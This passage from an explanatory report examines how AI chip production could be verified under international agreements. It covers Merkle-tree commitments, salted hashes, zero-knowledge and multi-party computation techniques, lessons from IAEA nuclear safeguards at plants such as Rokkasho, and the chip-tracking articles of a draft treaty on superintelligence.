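If an employee later edits an entry, its leaf changes, and so does every hash between that leaf and the root. TSMC can locate the edit by comparing the new tree with a stored copy from the top down, which takes ten comparisons. But a deleted entry can't be recovered from the root, and nobody will notice the deletion until someone recalculates the root from the full list. An agreement would have to specify who recalculates the root and how often.

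The proposal would also have to specify what happens when the hash values differ. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working paper about monitoring AI data centres, Cankaya warns that a failed hash check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a flipped bit or a software fault, and that an agreement that treated every fault as a violation would soon collapse. In a chip factory, ordinary corrections would cause mismatches too, for example when engineers decide that some failed dies are usable after all. The simplest solution is to leave the old entry in place and add a new one that corrects it.

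### Adding chips without rewriting the list

Cankaya models a growing list on Certificate Transparency, a system that has recorded website certificates since 2013. Browsers use a certificate to check which public key belongs to a website. They accept certificates from many authorities, so one hacked authority could issue a false certificate for a bank or an email service. Certificate Transparency makes false certificates visible because operators enter certificates in public logs, each of which is a growing Merkle tree.

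A log has to be append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but not change old ones. Outsiders can check this without downloading the log. Suppose it has four entries and then grows to eight. With *H* for the hash function, the two roots are:

*root₄ = H(hash of entries 1–2, hash of entries 3–4)*

*root₈ = H(root₄, hash of entries 5–8)*

Someone who saved the first root asks the operator for the hash of entries 5 to 8, hashes it together with the saved root, and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had changed any of the first four entries, it could not find a value that would make the roots match. Records of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the method is the same.

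A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing a false certificate to its victim and a clean log to everyone else. Each log would pass the append-only check. To make this detectable, the operator must sign every root together with the log's size and the time, and outsiders compare the signed roots. Two different roots for the same size prove that the operator kept two logs. If the sizes differ, the outsiders ask for proof that one log extends the other, which the operator can't provide. Cochinescu (2026), who proposes an audit system for supply chains in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, notes that transparency logs make this deception detectable without trusted hardware. TSMC could make the deception harder still by sending each root to several governments and printing it in newspapers.

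TSMC's record would be less reassuring than Certificate Transparency in two respects. Certificate logs are public, so website owners can search them for certificates they never requested. TSMC would keep its entries secret, so outsiders could not look for errors. Browsers such as Chrome also reject certificates without evidence of logging, which makes an unlogged certificate almost useless, whereas an accelerator runs whether or not TSMC has logged it. Inspected data centres could refuse unlogged chips, but the owner of a secret data centre would prefer them.

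### What a proof can reveal

Cankaya writes that the commitment "costs practically nothing and reveals no sensitive info". TSMC would publish only a new root after each batch of chips, without giving the batch's size, and could show the entries to cleared inspectors if necessary. The root alone reveals almost nothing, because anyone testing a guess against it would have to guess the whole list at once. However, TSMC would reveal more later, when it proves that a particular chip is on the list.

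The first of the ten hashes in that proof is the neighbouring chip's leaf. If that leaf is a plain hash of an ID laid out like Tegra's, the inspector can recover the ID by guessing. Equipment that computes ten billion hashes a second would need about nine seconds to try the roughly 91 billion possible IDs of one chip model from one fab.

The next four hashes cover groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 chips. If TSMC lists chips in the order of their positions on the wafer, the inspector can guess those groups as well. Sixteen chips can occupy the next 30 positions in about 145 million ways, and the same equipment could test them all in under a second. The inspector could use a single proof to work out which of about 50 neighbouring positions had produced a finished accelerator, and so estimate the yield, which foundries try to keep secret.

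TSMC can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it, and keeping the salt secret until it opens that entry. With a 128-bit salt, an attacker who guessed the right ID would still have to try up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts to confirm it, which would take more than 10²⁰ years at ten billion hashes a second. Each entry needs its own salt, because opening one entry would otherwise reveal the salt for all of them. Cochinescu's design also uses fresh randomness for every claim a company commits to.

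Nobody can check an entry against the root without its salt, even if the entry itself is intact. A company could try to block an investigation by claiming to have lost the salts, so an agreement should treat a lost salt as a missing record.

The length of a proof also reveals roughly how many chips are on the list. If a proof has ten hashes, the list has between 513 and 1,024 entries. To hide the number, TSMC could pad every batch with random dummy entries to the same size, such as 1,048,576, so that every proof had 20 hashes. TSMC would have to identify the dummies when inspectors eventually counted the chips.

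The timing of updates could still reveal TSMC's output. If TSMC published a root whenever it finished a lot, and the number of roots rose from 30 one week to 60 the next, its competitors could infer that output had doubled. A fixed schedule would hide this, provided that the root also changed on days without new chips, which TSMC could ensure by adding a dummy entry. But a slower schedule leaves more time for tampering. With weekly updates, an insider has up to a week to alter a new entry before the next root commits TSMC to it.

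Cankaya is right that the commitment would take little computing, since even 20 million chips need only about 40 million hashes, which an ordinary laptop can compute in less than a minute. TSMC would spend more on storing the entries and salts for many years and on checking its customer contracts. A published root would also confirm that the list exists, and governments might then demand to see it. TSMC, which withheld its customers' names from the US government in 2021, has reason to avoid such demands.

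### Entries that were false before publication

A commitment protects a record only from the moment of publication. Its effect depends on what someone changes and when:

| Event | Does the published root expose it? |
|---|---|
| An employee deletes a chip after publication | Yes, once someone recalculates the root |
| An employee changes a chip's recipient after publication | Yes, if the entry includes the recipient |
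| TSMC enters the same die twice, as good and as failed, and later shows only one entry | Only if inspectors open the whole list |
| TSMC omits a lot before publication | No |
| TSMC records good dies as failures before publication | No |
| TSMC lists chips that it never made | No |

Cochinescu explains that a tamper-proof ledger can stop a company from denying what it said but cannot ensure that the statement is true. The *ECO/CPO-DAG* design therefore detects signed statements that contradict each other. If the foundry signs a statement that it sent 966 dies and the packager signs one that it received 940, anyone can use the two statements to prove the contradiction, but not to prove which company is wrong. The design does not detect false statements that are consistent with each other.

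Cankaya argues that early omission is contrived, but considers only chips made in secret. Someone could also delete a chip's entry after the chip is made but before TSMC first commits to the record. A government that bought 50,000 ordinary accelerators in 2024 could have an insider remove them from the record in the week before TSMC publishes its first root, without having planned this in 2024. This strengthens the case for publishing soon, since every month of delay leaves more time for such changes, but it also makes the first root less trustworthy than Cankaya suggests.

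Cankaya's later paper makes a much more suspicious assumption. In its worst case, the party under inspection is "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies". The paper applies this to data centres, but if it held for Taiwan's government and TSMC, the foundry could leave out a few lots of chips made after an agreement before publishing each root, and every root would still match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead proposes putting inspectors and cameras in the fabs to address unauthorised production.

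A list of AI chips might well have left out the dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo, for the more ordinary reason that TSMC apparently didn't know they were for Huawei. If TSMC had instead committed to a list of every die from its advanced processes, those dies would have been on it under Sophgo's name. Investigators could then have asked TSMC for those entries and counted them, without wondering whether anyone had shortened the list after the scandal began. The wider list would take more storage but would not depend on TSMC's judgement of what counts as an AI chip.

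### Who has the list

Cankaya infers that TSMC holds the record, but a tester usually writes the ID during wafer test, and another company may do that test. Hasler (2022), in *P4*, a report on privacy in chip testing, describes an industry divided among foundries, designers without factories, test houses and suppliers of design software. For the invented lot, these companies might hold the following lists:

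| Company | What it can list | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Every die position on the 23 finished wafers | 1,380 |
| Company that did the wafer test | Dies that passed | 966 |
| Packager | Packages that passed final test | 900 |
| Designer | Device certificates, if it issues one per finished package | 900 |

If the ID consists of the lot, wafer and position, TSMC can calculate all 1,380 IDs from its wafer records, but without the test results it would not know which 966 belong to working dies. If the designer chose random or encrypted IDs, TSMC could not calculate them and would need the tester's file. The most complete list of Nvidia's accelerators could therefore be at TSMC, at a test house or at Nvidia, which may well need the IDs to issue certificates and handle returns.

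Each company could commit to its own list on the same day. TSMC would commit to its list of wafers, the tester to its results, the packager to its list of finished units, and Nvidia to its certificates. None of them would have to hand over its database. This would also make early omissions harder, because a government that wanted to hide 50,000 accelerators would have to remove them from all four lists before the deadline.

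### Adding up numbers that stay hidden

Inspectors would still need to add up and compare the lists, which normally means reading them. A zero-knowledge proof can sometimes make that unnecessary, because it lets a verifier confirm that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data.

Totals are one of the easier cases. A Pedersen commitment hides a number *m* with the help of a random number *r*. Two public values, *g* and *h*, are the same for everyone:

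*C(m, r) = gᵐ × hʳ*

All the multiplication takes place in a number system in which nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to the exponents. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them:

*C(m₁, r₁) × C(m₂, r₂) = C(m₁ + m₂, r₁ + r₂)*

A packager could publish one such commitment for each lot, then reveal only the year's total and the sum of its random numbers. The inspector multiplies the commitments and checks that the result matches these two figures. Each lot's output stays secret. The packager could understate the total by inventing a lot with an output of −50 accelerators, so it must also supply a range proof for each commitment. This is a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden number lies between set limits, such as 0 and 1,500.

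A more ambitious proof would start from the Merkle root and show that the tree contains exactly 900 entries marked as having passed final test, with no ID appearing twice. Such proofs can take a lot of computing. Cankaya's later paper treats them as a backup plan for checking AI workloads and cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens. Counting chips takes much less arithmetic than running a language model, although ordinary hash functions are awkward to handle inside such a proof.

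*A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) classes tracking a product's origin as at the pilot stage, and proofs about aggregate properties of business records as only a proof of concept. In *OreProof*, a newer paper on gold, Hrabar, Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues (2026) built a prototype in which a supplier commits to private data about a batch and then proves that its origin is on an approved list, or that its purity is above a minimum. The prototype groups many events under one Merkle root, as Cankaya proposes for chips. An outsider could infer three of the four types of confidential information when the researchers recorded everything openly, and none when they used the proofs.

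OreProof ran on a public test network and proves facts about individual batches, not how much gold a company produced. Refining mixes gold from different mines, and the prototype marks the origin of uncertain inputs as unknown. Chips are easier to trace because each die keeps its identity.

When the numbers belong to several companies, they can use secure multi-party computation. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which companies encode their data and send the pieces to several computing parties, who calculate the result without seeing the data. Suppose that three packagers have made 900, 1,200 and 700 accelerators and want to give an inspectorate only the sum. Each splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it, if one keeps only the last four digits:

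| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packager A | 4,127 | 8,350 | 8,423 | 900 |
| Packager B | 2,968 | 6,014 | 2,218 | 1,200 |
| Packager C | 9,505 | 1,333 | 9,862 | 700 |
| Sum (last four digits) | 6,600 | 5,697 | 503 | 2,800 |

Each server adds up its own column and passes only that sum to the inspectorate, which adds the three sums to get 2,800. Working out any packager's number would take the data from all three servers. The United States, China and a third country might each run one, and the packagers' numbers would stay secret as long as at least one country refused to cooperate with the others.

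*Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol* (2023) extends a related technique that lets two companies total the values attached to identifiers they share, without showing each other the rest of their lists. If a foundry entered its 966 good dies and a packager entered the 940 it had recorded, each with a value of 1, a total of 940 would show that 26 dies were missing from the packager's list. The memory maker and the packager could compare the serial numbers of memory stacks in the same way.

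People have used multi-party computation for real business since at least the early 2010s. *The Crypto-democracy and the Trustworthy* (2014) describes an auction in which Danish farmers traded rights to produce sugar beet. Three institutions jointly calculated the market price and the quantity sold, and the method was secure as long as most of them were honest. *Ensuring Confidentiality in Supply Chains With an Application to Life-Cycle Assessment* finds that companies still make little use of such techniques, largely because they expect them to be slow. Calculating a production total as above takes very little computing, so speed should not be a serious obstacle.

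The most mature demonstration with supply-chain data may be SC4EU, an EU-funded project that uses multi-party computation to survey chipmakers, their direct customers and the makers of finished products, such as cars. CORDIS's *True demand-driven semiconductor supply chains for Europe*, the project's official progress summary, reports that the first complete survey run had succeeded by November 2025 and that six types of survey were in operation. The questions for chipmakers cover sales forecasts, inventory and cancelled orders, broken down by process generation. Inventory is one of the subjects on which TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix gave Commerce little information in 2021.

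*Schlussbericht GAIA-X 4 PLC-AAD Infineon Technologies AG* (Ehm and Ulrich, 2026) describes the German chipmaker Infineon's work on the method in an earlier project, which ended in March 2025. Another German project, Semiconductor-X, has worked on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The project aimed to let companies analyse both production and supply-chain data in this way, according to DLR's *Data protection-friendly technologies for the semiconductor industry*. Its partners include Intel, Infineon and Bosch (Fraunhofer AISEC, *Strengthening Cybersecurity in Industrial Data Rooms*).

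These projects are meant to improve forecasts and make supplies more reliable, so their participants gain little by lying. SC4EU's servers use whatever figures a company enters, so a company hiding accelerators could enter a false one. A chip balance would need a computation that accepts only figures matching the companies' earlier commitments. Cryptographers know how to add such a check, but neither SC4EU nor OreProof has used one to total the output of several factories.

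## How nuclear inspectors test an operator's records

Cryptography cannot show whether a company's figures were true in the first place. To find out, someone has to compare them with physical objects. Nuclear inspectors have done this since the 1960s, and they too start from the inspected company's own records.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn the uranium and plutonium in their power industries into bombs. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires those countries to accept the checks, which the IAEA calls safeguards.

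### The operator's books

Each country declares its nuclear sites to the IAEA and makes the companies that run them, called operators, keep accounts. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA distinguishes accounting records, which give the quantity of material on hand and every change to it, from operating records, which describe how the plant ran. For example, a reactor's operating records include its power output, which an inspector can use to work out how much plutonium it should have made. Weighing slips, laboratory results and shipping papers support the individual entries.

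Inspectors first check that the operator's reports match its books. They also compare the books with those of other sites. If one plant records sending 100 kg of uranium oxide in a drum and the next plant measures 95 kg, the missing 5 kg is called a shipper/receiver difference, and it may be a measurement error or a theft. Inspectors then examine the material itself. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), whose inspectors work alongside the IAEA's, lists the usual tasks: counting items, reading their identifiers, measuring radiation, taking samples for a laboratory, and collecting data from seals and cameras.

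Some of this routine began as commercial checking. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, trace it to West Valley in New York State, where the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969. (Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel to extract its plutonium and uranium.) The plant settled its bills using a report on the material it had recovered, so its customers usually sent independent agents to watch the important measurements. Some later sent samples to their own laboratories, and the IAEA eventually did the same. Chip designers also have a financial interest in accurate counts from their foundries and packagers, but only for their own orders.

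### Material unaccounted for

The IAEA divides each site into areas small enough for the operator to measure everything that enters, leaves or stays there. For each area and period, the operator calculates:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Receipts include every other increase, such as plutonium produced in a reactor, and shipments include every other decrease, such as measured waste. The first three terms give the expected stock, as in a chip balance. The operator determines the closing stock by taking a physical inventory, which inspectors then verify.

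A packager's warehouse would work the same way. If it started the month with 200 accelerators, received 900 from final test and shipped 850, it should have 250 left. If a count finds only 245, five are unaccounted for.

For separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other result as a sign of a problem, if only a bookkeeping mistake. Powders, liquids and gases, known as bulk material, almost never balance exactly. Every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, and some material stays in pipes and filters. In the 1970s the IAEA drew up values for the uncertainty it expects, based on operating experience:

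| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap store | 4% |
| Separate waste store | 25% |

A one per cent error amounts to more plutonium at a larger plant. A reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year from 30 tonnes of fuel, so its expected uncertainty was about 3 kg. The plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. At the same ratio it would produce 8,000 kg of plutonium, with an uncertainty of 80 kg, which is ten times the amount the IAEA assumes is enough for a bomb.

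Inspectors usually investigate a discrepancy as a possible loss only if it exceeds two or three standard deviations. For one annual balance at Rokkasho, that threshold would be 160 to 240 kg of plutonium, so an operator could remove enough for several bombs without falsifying any records, and the loss would look like measurement error. The operator could also take the material and leave it in the books as closing stock. The accounts would then balance, and inspectors would have to measure the containers again to detect the loss.

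### Finished packages and production losses

Finished accelerators are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate items that inspectors can count. A thief could take 2 per cent of the plutonium powder from each of 50 drums, and the scales might not be accurate enough to show the loss. This method would not work with accelerators, because removing part of one would stop it working.

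The earlier stages of production are harder to balance. In the invented lot described above, 600 of the 1,500 die positions never became accelerators. The factory can count these losses exactly, whereas a plutonium plant can only measure its waste approximately. But the inspector cannot predict the yield precisely, and cannot count the failed dies once the factory has crushed them. For the inspector, the losses are then much like bulk material.

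The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" (MUF stands for material unaccounted for) for items such as waste and discards that an operator can adjust, if nobody verifies them, until the balance gives the result the operator wants. In a chip factory, yield losses would be the MUF tuners. If the foundry records 60 good dies as failures and sends them to an undeclared buyer, its balance is exactly zero.

If a foundry keeps its failed dies until inspectors have checked a sample, its losses can be counted as individual items. Weighing crushed scrap would be a poor substitute, because the foundry could make up any missing weight with other silicon.

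A country can also ask the IAEA to protect trade secrets inside a plant by drawing a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive process step. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that area. A similar boundary around a fab's production floor would let inspectors count blank wafers going in and finished or scrapped wafers coming out, without learning the recipe for any step in between.

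### How many packages to check

Inspectors seldom have time to examine every item, so they choose some at random. Suppose a packager presents a list of 900 accelerators in its warehouse, but 45 of them are non-working replicas. If an inspector checks *n* of the *N* packages, each replica has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping. The chance that all *d* replicas escape is therefore about:

*b = (1 − n/N)ᵈ*

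Solving for *n* gives the IAEA's sampling formula:

*n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))*

Here *b* is the chance of missing the fraud that the inspectorate is willing to accept. With 900 packages, 45 replicas and a *b* of 5 per cent:

*n = 900 × (1 − 0.05^(1/45)) = 900 × 0.0644 ≈ 58*

The formula is slightly cautious. With 58 checks, the exact chance of missing every replica is about 4.6 per cent. The required sample depends much more on the share of false packages than on the length of the list:

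| Packages on the list | False packages | Checks needed for *b* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 855 |
| 900 | 5 | 406 |
| 900 | 45 | 58 |
| 900,000 | 45 | 57,964 |
| 900,000 | 45,000 | 60 |

The inspectorate does not know how many packages are false, so it has to decide how large a fraud to detect. The IAEA sets this size by dividing the quantity that matters, such as 8 kg of plutonium, by the average amount in each item. If an AI agreement set its limit at 10,000 accelerators, inspectors would need to check about 150 from a year's production of 500,000. If the next model were twice as fast and the agreement halved the limit to 5,000, they would need to check 300.

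The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every false package in the sample. If the inspector recognised only 80 per cent of them, the chance of missing the fraud with 58 checks would rise from about 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Most importantly, the formula covers only the items the operator shows to the inspector. If the packager made 945 accelerators, presented 900 and secretly shipped the other 45, an inspector who checked all 900 would find nothing wrong. Sampling can show that a list contains few false entries, but not that the list is complete.

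### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material. A passive seal has unique markings that are hard to copy, while an active seal contains electronics that record each opening. Inspectors also examine the container, since someone could cut through the back without touching the seal. If the seal and container are intact, the previous count still holds and inspectors don't have to repeat it. A packager could likewise keep finished accelerators under seals and cameras until it shipped them.

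Seals work poorly on a production line, where material moves all day. The IAEA therefore uses random, short-notice inspections at fuel fabrication plants. The operator sends production data to an electronic mailbox during production and keeps the declared items on site for an agreed time. When inspectors arrive, the operator cannot change what it has already declared, and it does not know which items they will check. A packager could similarly declare its output every evening and hold each accelerator for two days before shipping it.

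Inspectors sometimes visit several sites at once, because an operator short of material might borrow some from another site for the day of the inspection. AI chips are small and valuable enough to send overnight by air, so an operator could do the same with them if inspectors only counted boxes. If inspectors also read an electronic identity from each chip, they would notice the same chip at two sites.

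### Rokkasho's shared instruments

At a large automated plant, inspectors have to rely more on instruments than on direct observation. Rokkasho is the best-documented example. The IAEA began work on the plant in 1987, and between 1988 and 1992 more than 50 specialists from five countries discussed how to inspect it. They preferred independent instruments, but there was too little money and space to duplicate everything, so they accepted that the IAEA would sometimes share instruments with Japan's government or the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited.

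A shared instrument needs authentication, which the IAEA defines as assurance that data are genuine and come from that particular instrument. Ehinger and Johnson describe several methods used at Rokkasho:

- Inspectors put the hardware in sealed enclosures and run its cables through protected conduits.
- Software signs the data before forwarding them, so that inspectors can detect later changes.
- Inspectors test the instrument with sealed reference samples whose contents they already know.
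- They compare related readings, such as the levels in two connected tanks.
- They take random samples at short notice for a separate analysis.

The plant's automatic sampling system, for instance, belongs to the operator. The IAEA added equipment that tracks each of its sample vials from the inspectors' laboratory to the sampling point and back, and confirms that the sample came from the right tank.

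According to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, the IAEA and Japan have run that laboratory jointly since 2005. The operator also agreed to let its own laboratory analyse samples for the inspectors if necessary. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* lists authenticating samples and analytical procedures among the difficulties with this arrangement, because the operator had designed its laboratory for process control and its own accounts.

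The operator should normally declare its figures before it receives any of the IAEA's measurements, because it could otherwise adjust its figures to match. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, add that the inspectors' computers should have no physical connection to the plant's operating systems, so that nobody can blame the inspectors for a production fault. Highly sensitive design documents can stay at the plant in a store that both the IAEA and the government have sealed.

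Authentic data can still be wrong, because a digital signature confirms only that a measurement arrived unchanged. The operator built and tested an exact copy of the tank that measures dissolved fuel before installing the real one, but the first trials in the plant still revealed that air was collecting under metal sheaths around the measuring tubes and distorting the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost.

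### What Rokkasho cost

The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. Most of the systems originally had few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the cost significantly. Ehinger and Johnson give no total, but conclude that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment. Reviewing the camera footage also took a lot of inspectors' time. The IAEA couldn't afford the expense, so the Japanese government and the operator shared it.

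Even with all this equipment, the inspectors could not measure plutonium accurately enough to detect the loss of one bomb's worth. They knew this from the start and concentrated on continuous monitoring, to confirm that material was moving through the plant as the operator had declared. Both reports were written before the plant began commercial operation, so they are good evidence of how hard it is to set up such a system, but not of how well it works over the long term.

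NMCC's *Human and Financial Resources* lists 160 staff, 30 of them qualified inspectors, and an annual budget of about $30 million for work at Rokkasho and elsewhere in Japan. That budget would buy 2,000 to 3,000 accelerators at the $10,000 to $15,000 each that Epoch AI assumes for one AMD model. Chip companies could easily afford inspections on this scale and would probably worry more about lost production time and exposed secrets.

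### What a fab could seal, copy or measure again

The Rokkasho methods would apply to a few points in chip production, roughly as follows:

| Place | What inspectors could seal | What they could copy | What they could measure again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production floor | Their own wafer counters at the entrance and exit | Wafer numbers and times | The number of wafers in a random lot |
| MES servers | A separate recorder for incoming messages | Lot numbers, steps, quantities and scrap entries | The actual location and size of lots in the log |
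| Final test | The test machine's computer and cables | Pass-or-fail results with package identifiers | Reference packages and a random selection of rejects |
| Scrap store | Bins of failed dies and packages | Scrap entries | The number and identity of failed parts |
| Warehouse | Doors, pallets and boxes | Shipping records | The number and electronic identity of finished accelerators |

Test machines would be the closest equivalent to Rokkasho's measuring instruments. Inspectors could bring sealed reference packages, some good and some with known faults, and run them through a machine. Correct results would show that the machine was working properly that day. To find good packages that the factory had rejected on another day, inspectors would have to retest a sample from the reject bin, preferably on their own machine.

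Test programs would give inspectors more trouble than the hardware, because engineers revise them for new products and to improve yields. The instruments on a plutonium tank, by contrast, measure the same kind of liquid for decades. Requiring inspectors to approve each revision could delay production. Inspectors could instead let engineers change the programs freely, record a hash of every version, and rerun the reference packages after each change.

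The MES is harder to authenticate because the factory must be able to change its data. Inspectors could leave the server alone and send a copy of the messages over a one-way link to a recorder in a sealed cabinet. The one-way link would meet the requirement that inspectors' equipment cannot interfere with the plant. If someone later reduced the size of a lot in the MES, the recorder would still have the original figure. To protect the foundry's process, the link could leave out recipes and sensor readings, and the recorder could stay on site under two seals.

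The source of the copy would also matter. At the Karlsruhe plant, inspectors used unauthenticated paper charts of conditions in 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson considered the charts useful because falsifying many of them consistently by hand would have taken great effort. A computer, however, can generate thousands of consistent false messages in seconds. Inspectors would therefore want the recorder to receive messages directly from the production machines, before they reached a server that the factory could reprogram. Machines that ran with logging switched off would still send nothing, but they would leave the other traces of unrecorded wafers, such as worn parts and missing blanks.

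A large fab has too many machines for inspectors to authenticate them all. At Rokkasho, the IAEA reviewed hundreds of tanks and decided that just under 100 mattered for its purposes. It watched the operator calibrate the most important ones three times, watched others once, and accepted the operator's calibration data for the rest. In a chip factory, the final test machines and the exits would deserve the most attention. New fabs could include cabinets and cable routes for inspectors from the start, which would avoid much of the expense of adding them late, as happened at Rokkasho.

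### Sites that were not in the accounts

Accounting for nuclear material at declared sites has a good record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known case of a country trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's standard safeguards, which date from the early 1970s. Countries that wanted a bomb tended to build secret sites instead. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all did this while under these safeguards, and the IAEA's routine inspections missed the sites.

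The most serious failure of inspections was in Iraq, which came close to making nuclear weapons, partly in buildings next to those that inspectors were visiting. The full programme was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The standard agreements had given inspectors few ways to look for undeclared sites. According to Baker, historians think the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find such sites, considered a secret nuclear industry too difficult for most countries, and thought wider access would be politically unacceptable.

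After 1991 the IAEA started to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples and asking for the designs of new plants earlier. In 1997 it adopted a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must also report on uranium mines, centrifuge factories and other activities outside the ordinary accounts. With some restrictions, inspectors can visit almost any location in these countries, usually at 24 hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth to look for uranium particles, which is how they found evidence of undeclared activities at three sites in Iran.

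The protocol that gives inspectors this wider access is voluntary, and many countries have not accepted it. Inspectors also need to know where to look. Baker counts four countries in which the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on information from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished assessing whether 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements in force had undeclared material.

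A country cannot block the process simply by withholding evidence. In an older booklet, the IAEA said its governing board would inform the Security Council and the General Assembly of suspected violations and of cases where inspectors could not verify that no diversion had taken place. In practice, according to Baker, the IAEA does not report every anomaly and seems to reserve this step for clear evidence of serious violations.

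Inspectors can also sometimes test a country's account of its past. North Korea's first declaration gave a figure for the plutonium it had already processed, and the IAEA's initial inspections found that the true amount was higher. An inspectorate for AI chips would also have to check the opening stock, but chips do not leave radioactive residues that reveal how many a factory has made, so it would have to rely on old wafer records, suppliers' deliveries and identifiers from surviving chips.

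### Baker's comparison and its weak points

Baker concludes that, with two preparations, the main foreseeable obstacles to checking agreements on AI chips would resemble ones that governments overcame in nuclear arms control. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early and extend it later. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all declared sites and then to searches for undeclared ones.

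For chip factories, Baker outlines a system with meters on production machines, checks on material purchases, searches for undeclared machines, and guards at the exits. Each way of obtaining hidden chips would face at least five layers of detection, including satellite images, whistleblowers and inspections of data centres. Baker outlines the system to show that it is possible, not to recommend it. The layers are not fully independent, because a government that controlled the factory, its local suppliers and the shipping company could weaken several at once.

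Guarding factory exits would probably work less well for chips than it did for missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union stationed monitors outside a total of three missile assembly plants, where they inspected every vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile. A worker could carry several logic dies in a pocket. Smuggling out the dies for 50,000 accelerators this way would still take a long time, but monitors would have to search people and small parcels as well as lorries. The later New START treaty dropped this monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

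Baker also estimates the cost of inspecting chips in data centres. If a violation needed between 10,000 and 100,000 chips out of 2.5 billion, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. Baker estimates very roughly that the IAEA examines 140,000 nuclear items a year, plus 25,000 seals. Interruptions to data centres would cost about 0.006 per cent of the world's economic output, compared with 0.002 per cent for nuclear inspections. Baker calls these figures extremely rough. They also depend on inspectors being able to check a fab's output without stopping production, and Baker acknowledges that the cost could otherwise be much higher.

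Chips leave nothing like the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors find on walls and equipment, so searches for undeclared chip-making sites would have to rely on satellite images, equipment purchases and tips. But far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can handle uranium, so machines for a secret factory would be harder to obtain.

Nuclear inspections are a less encouraging precedent politically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections only at sites they choose to offer. A chip balance would have to cover the United States and China in full. The American and Soviet missile treaties are a closer model, since each side inspected the other, but the treaties allowed only 10 to 28 inspections a year and covered far fewer objects than a chip balance would.

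Another difficulty is that an inspection system can take decades to develop, while chip designers release new accelerators almost every year. More than 20 years after the IAEA began work on Rokkasho, Ehinger and Johnson were still writing of the "anticipated success" of its inspection system. But older chips quickly become a small part of total computing capacity, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for decades. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips that existed when inspections began would make up only about 6 per cent of it three years later.

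An agreement that slowed production would lose much of this advantage, because the older, less well-documented chips would remain a large share of the stock for longer.

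## Fab monitoring in proposed AI agreements

The agreements that would bring inspectors into chip factories are still proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most complete. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban large AI training runs until developers can make much more capable systems safely. A separate article of the draft covers chip production.

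### What the draft treaty requires

Under Article VI, an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the tracking of every new AI chip from the start of fabrication to installation in a declared facility. Tracking would cover the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant where tracking is not feasible would have to stop making AI chips until the Technical Body approved its monitoring.

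Scher and colleagues leave the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an annex, so Article VI does not settle whether this tracking would rely on factory records, inspectors or cameras. The article applies to plants "potentially producing" AI chips. If the annex kept that wording, inspectors could examine wafers like the ones TSMC made for Sophgo, even though TSMC apparently did not know those were for Huawei.

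Article V covers chips after production. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. The Technical Body could ask for chain-of-custody records, which name each holder of a chip. Broken, defective and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction. This rule would guard against working chips being recorded as retired in a chip balance. If the annex extended it to bare dies, it would also guard against fabs understating their yields by reporting good dies as defective.

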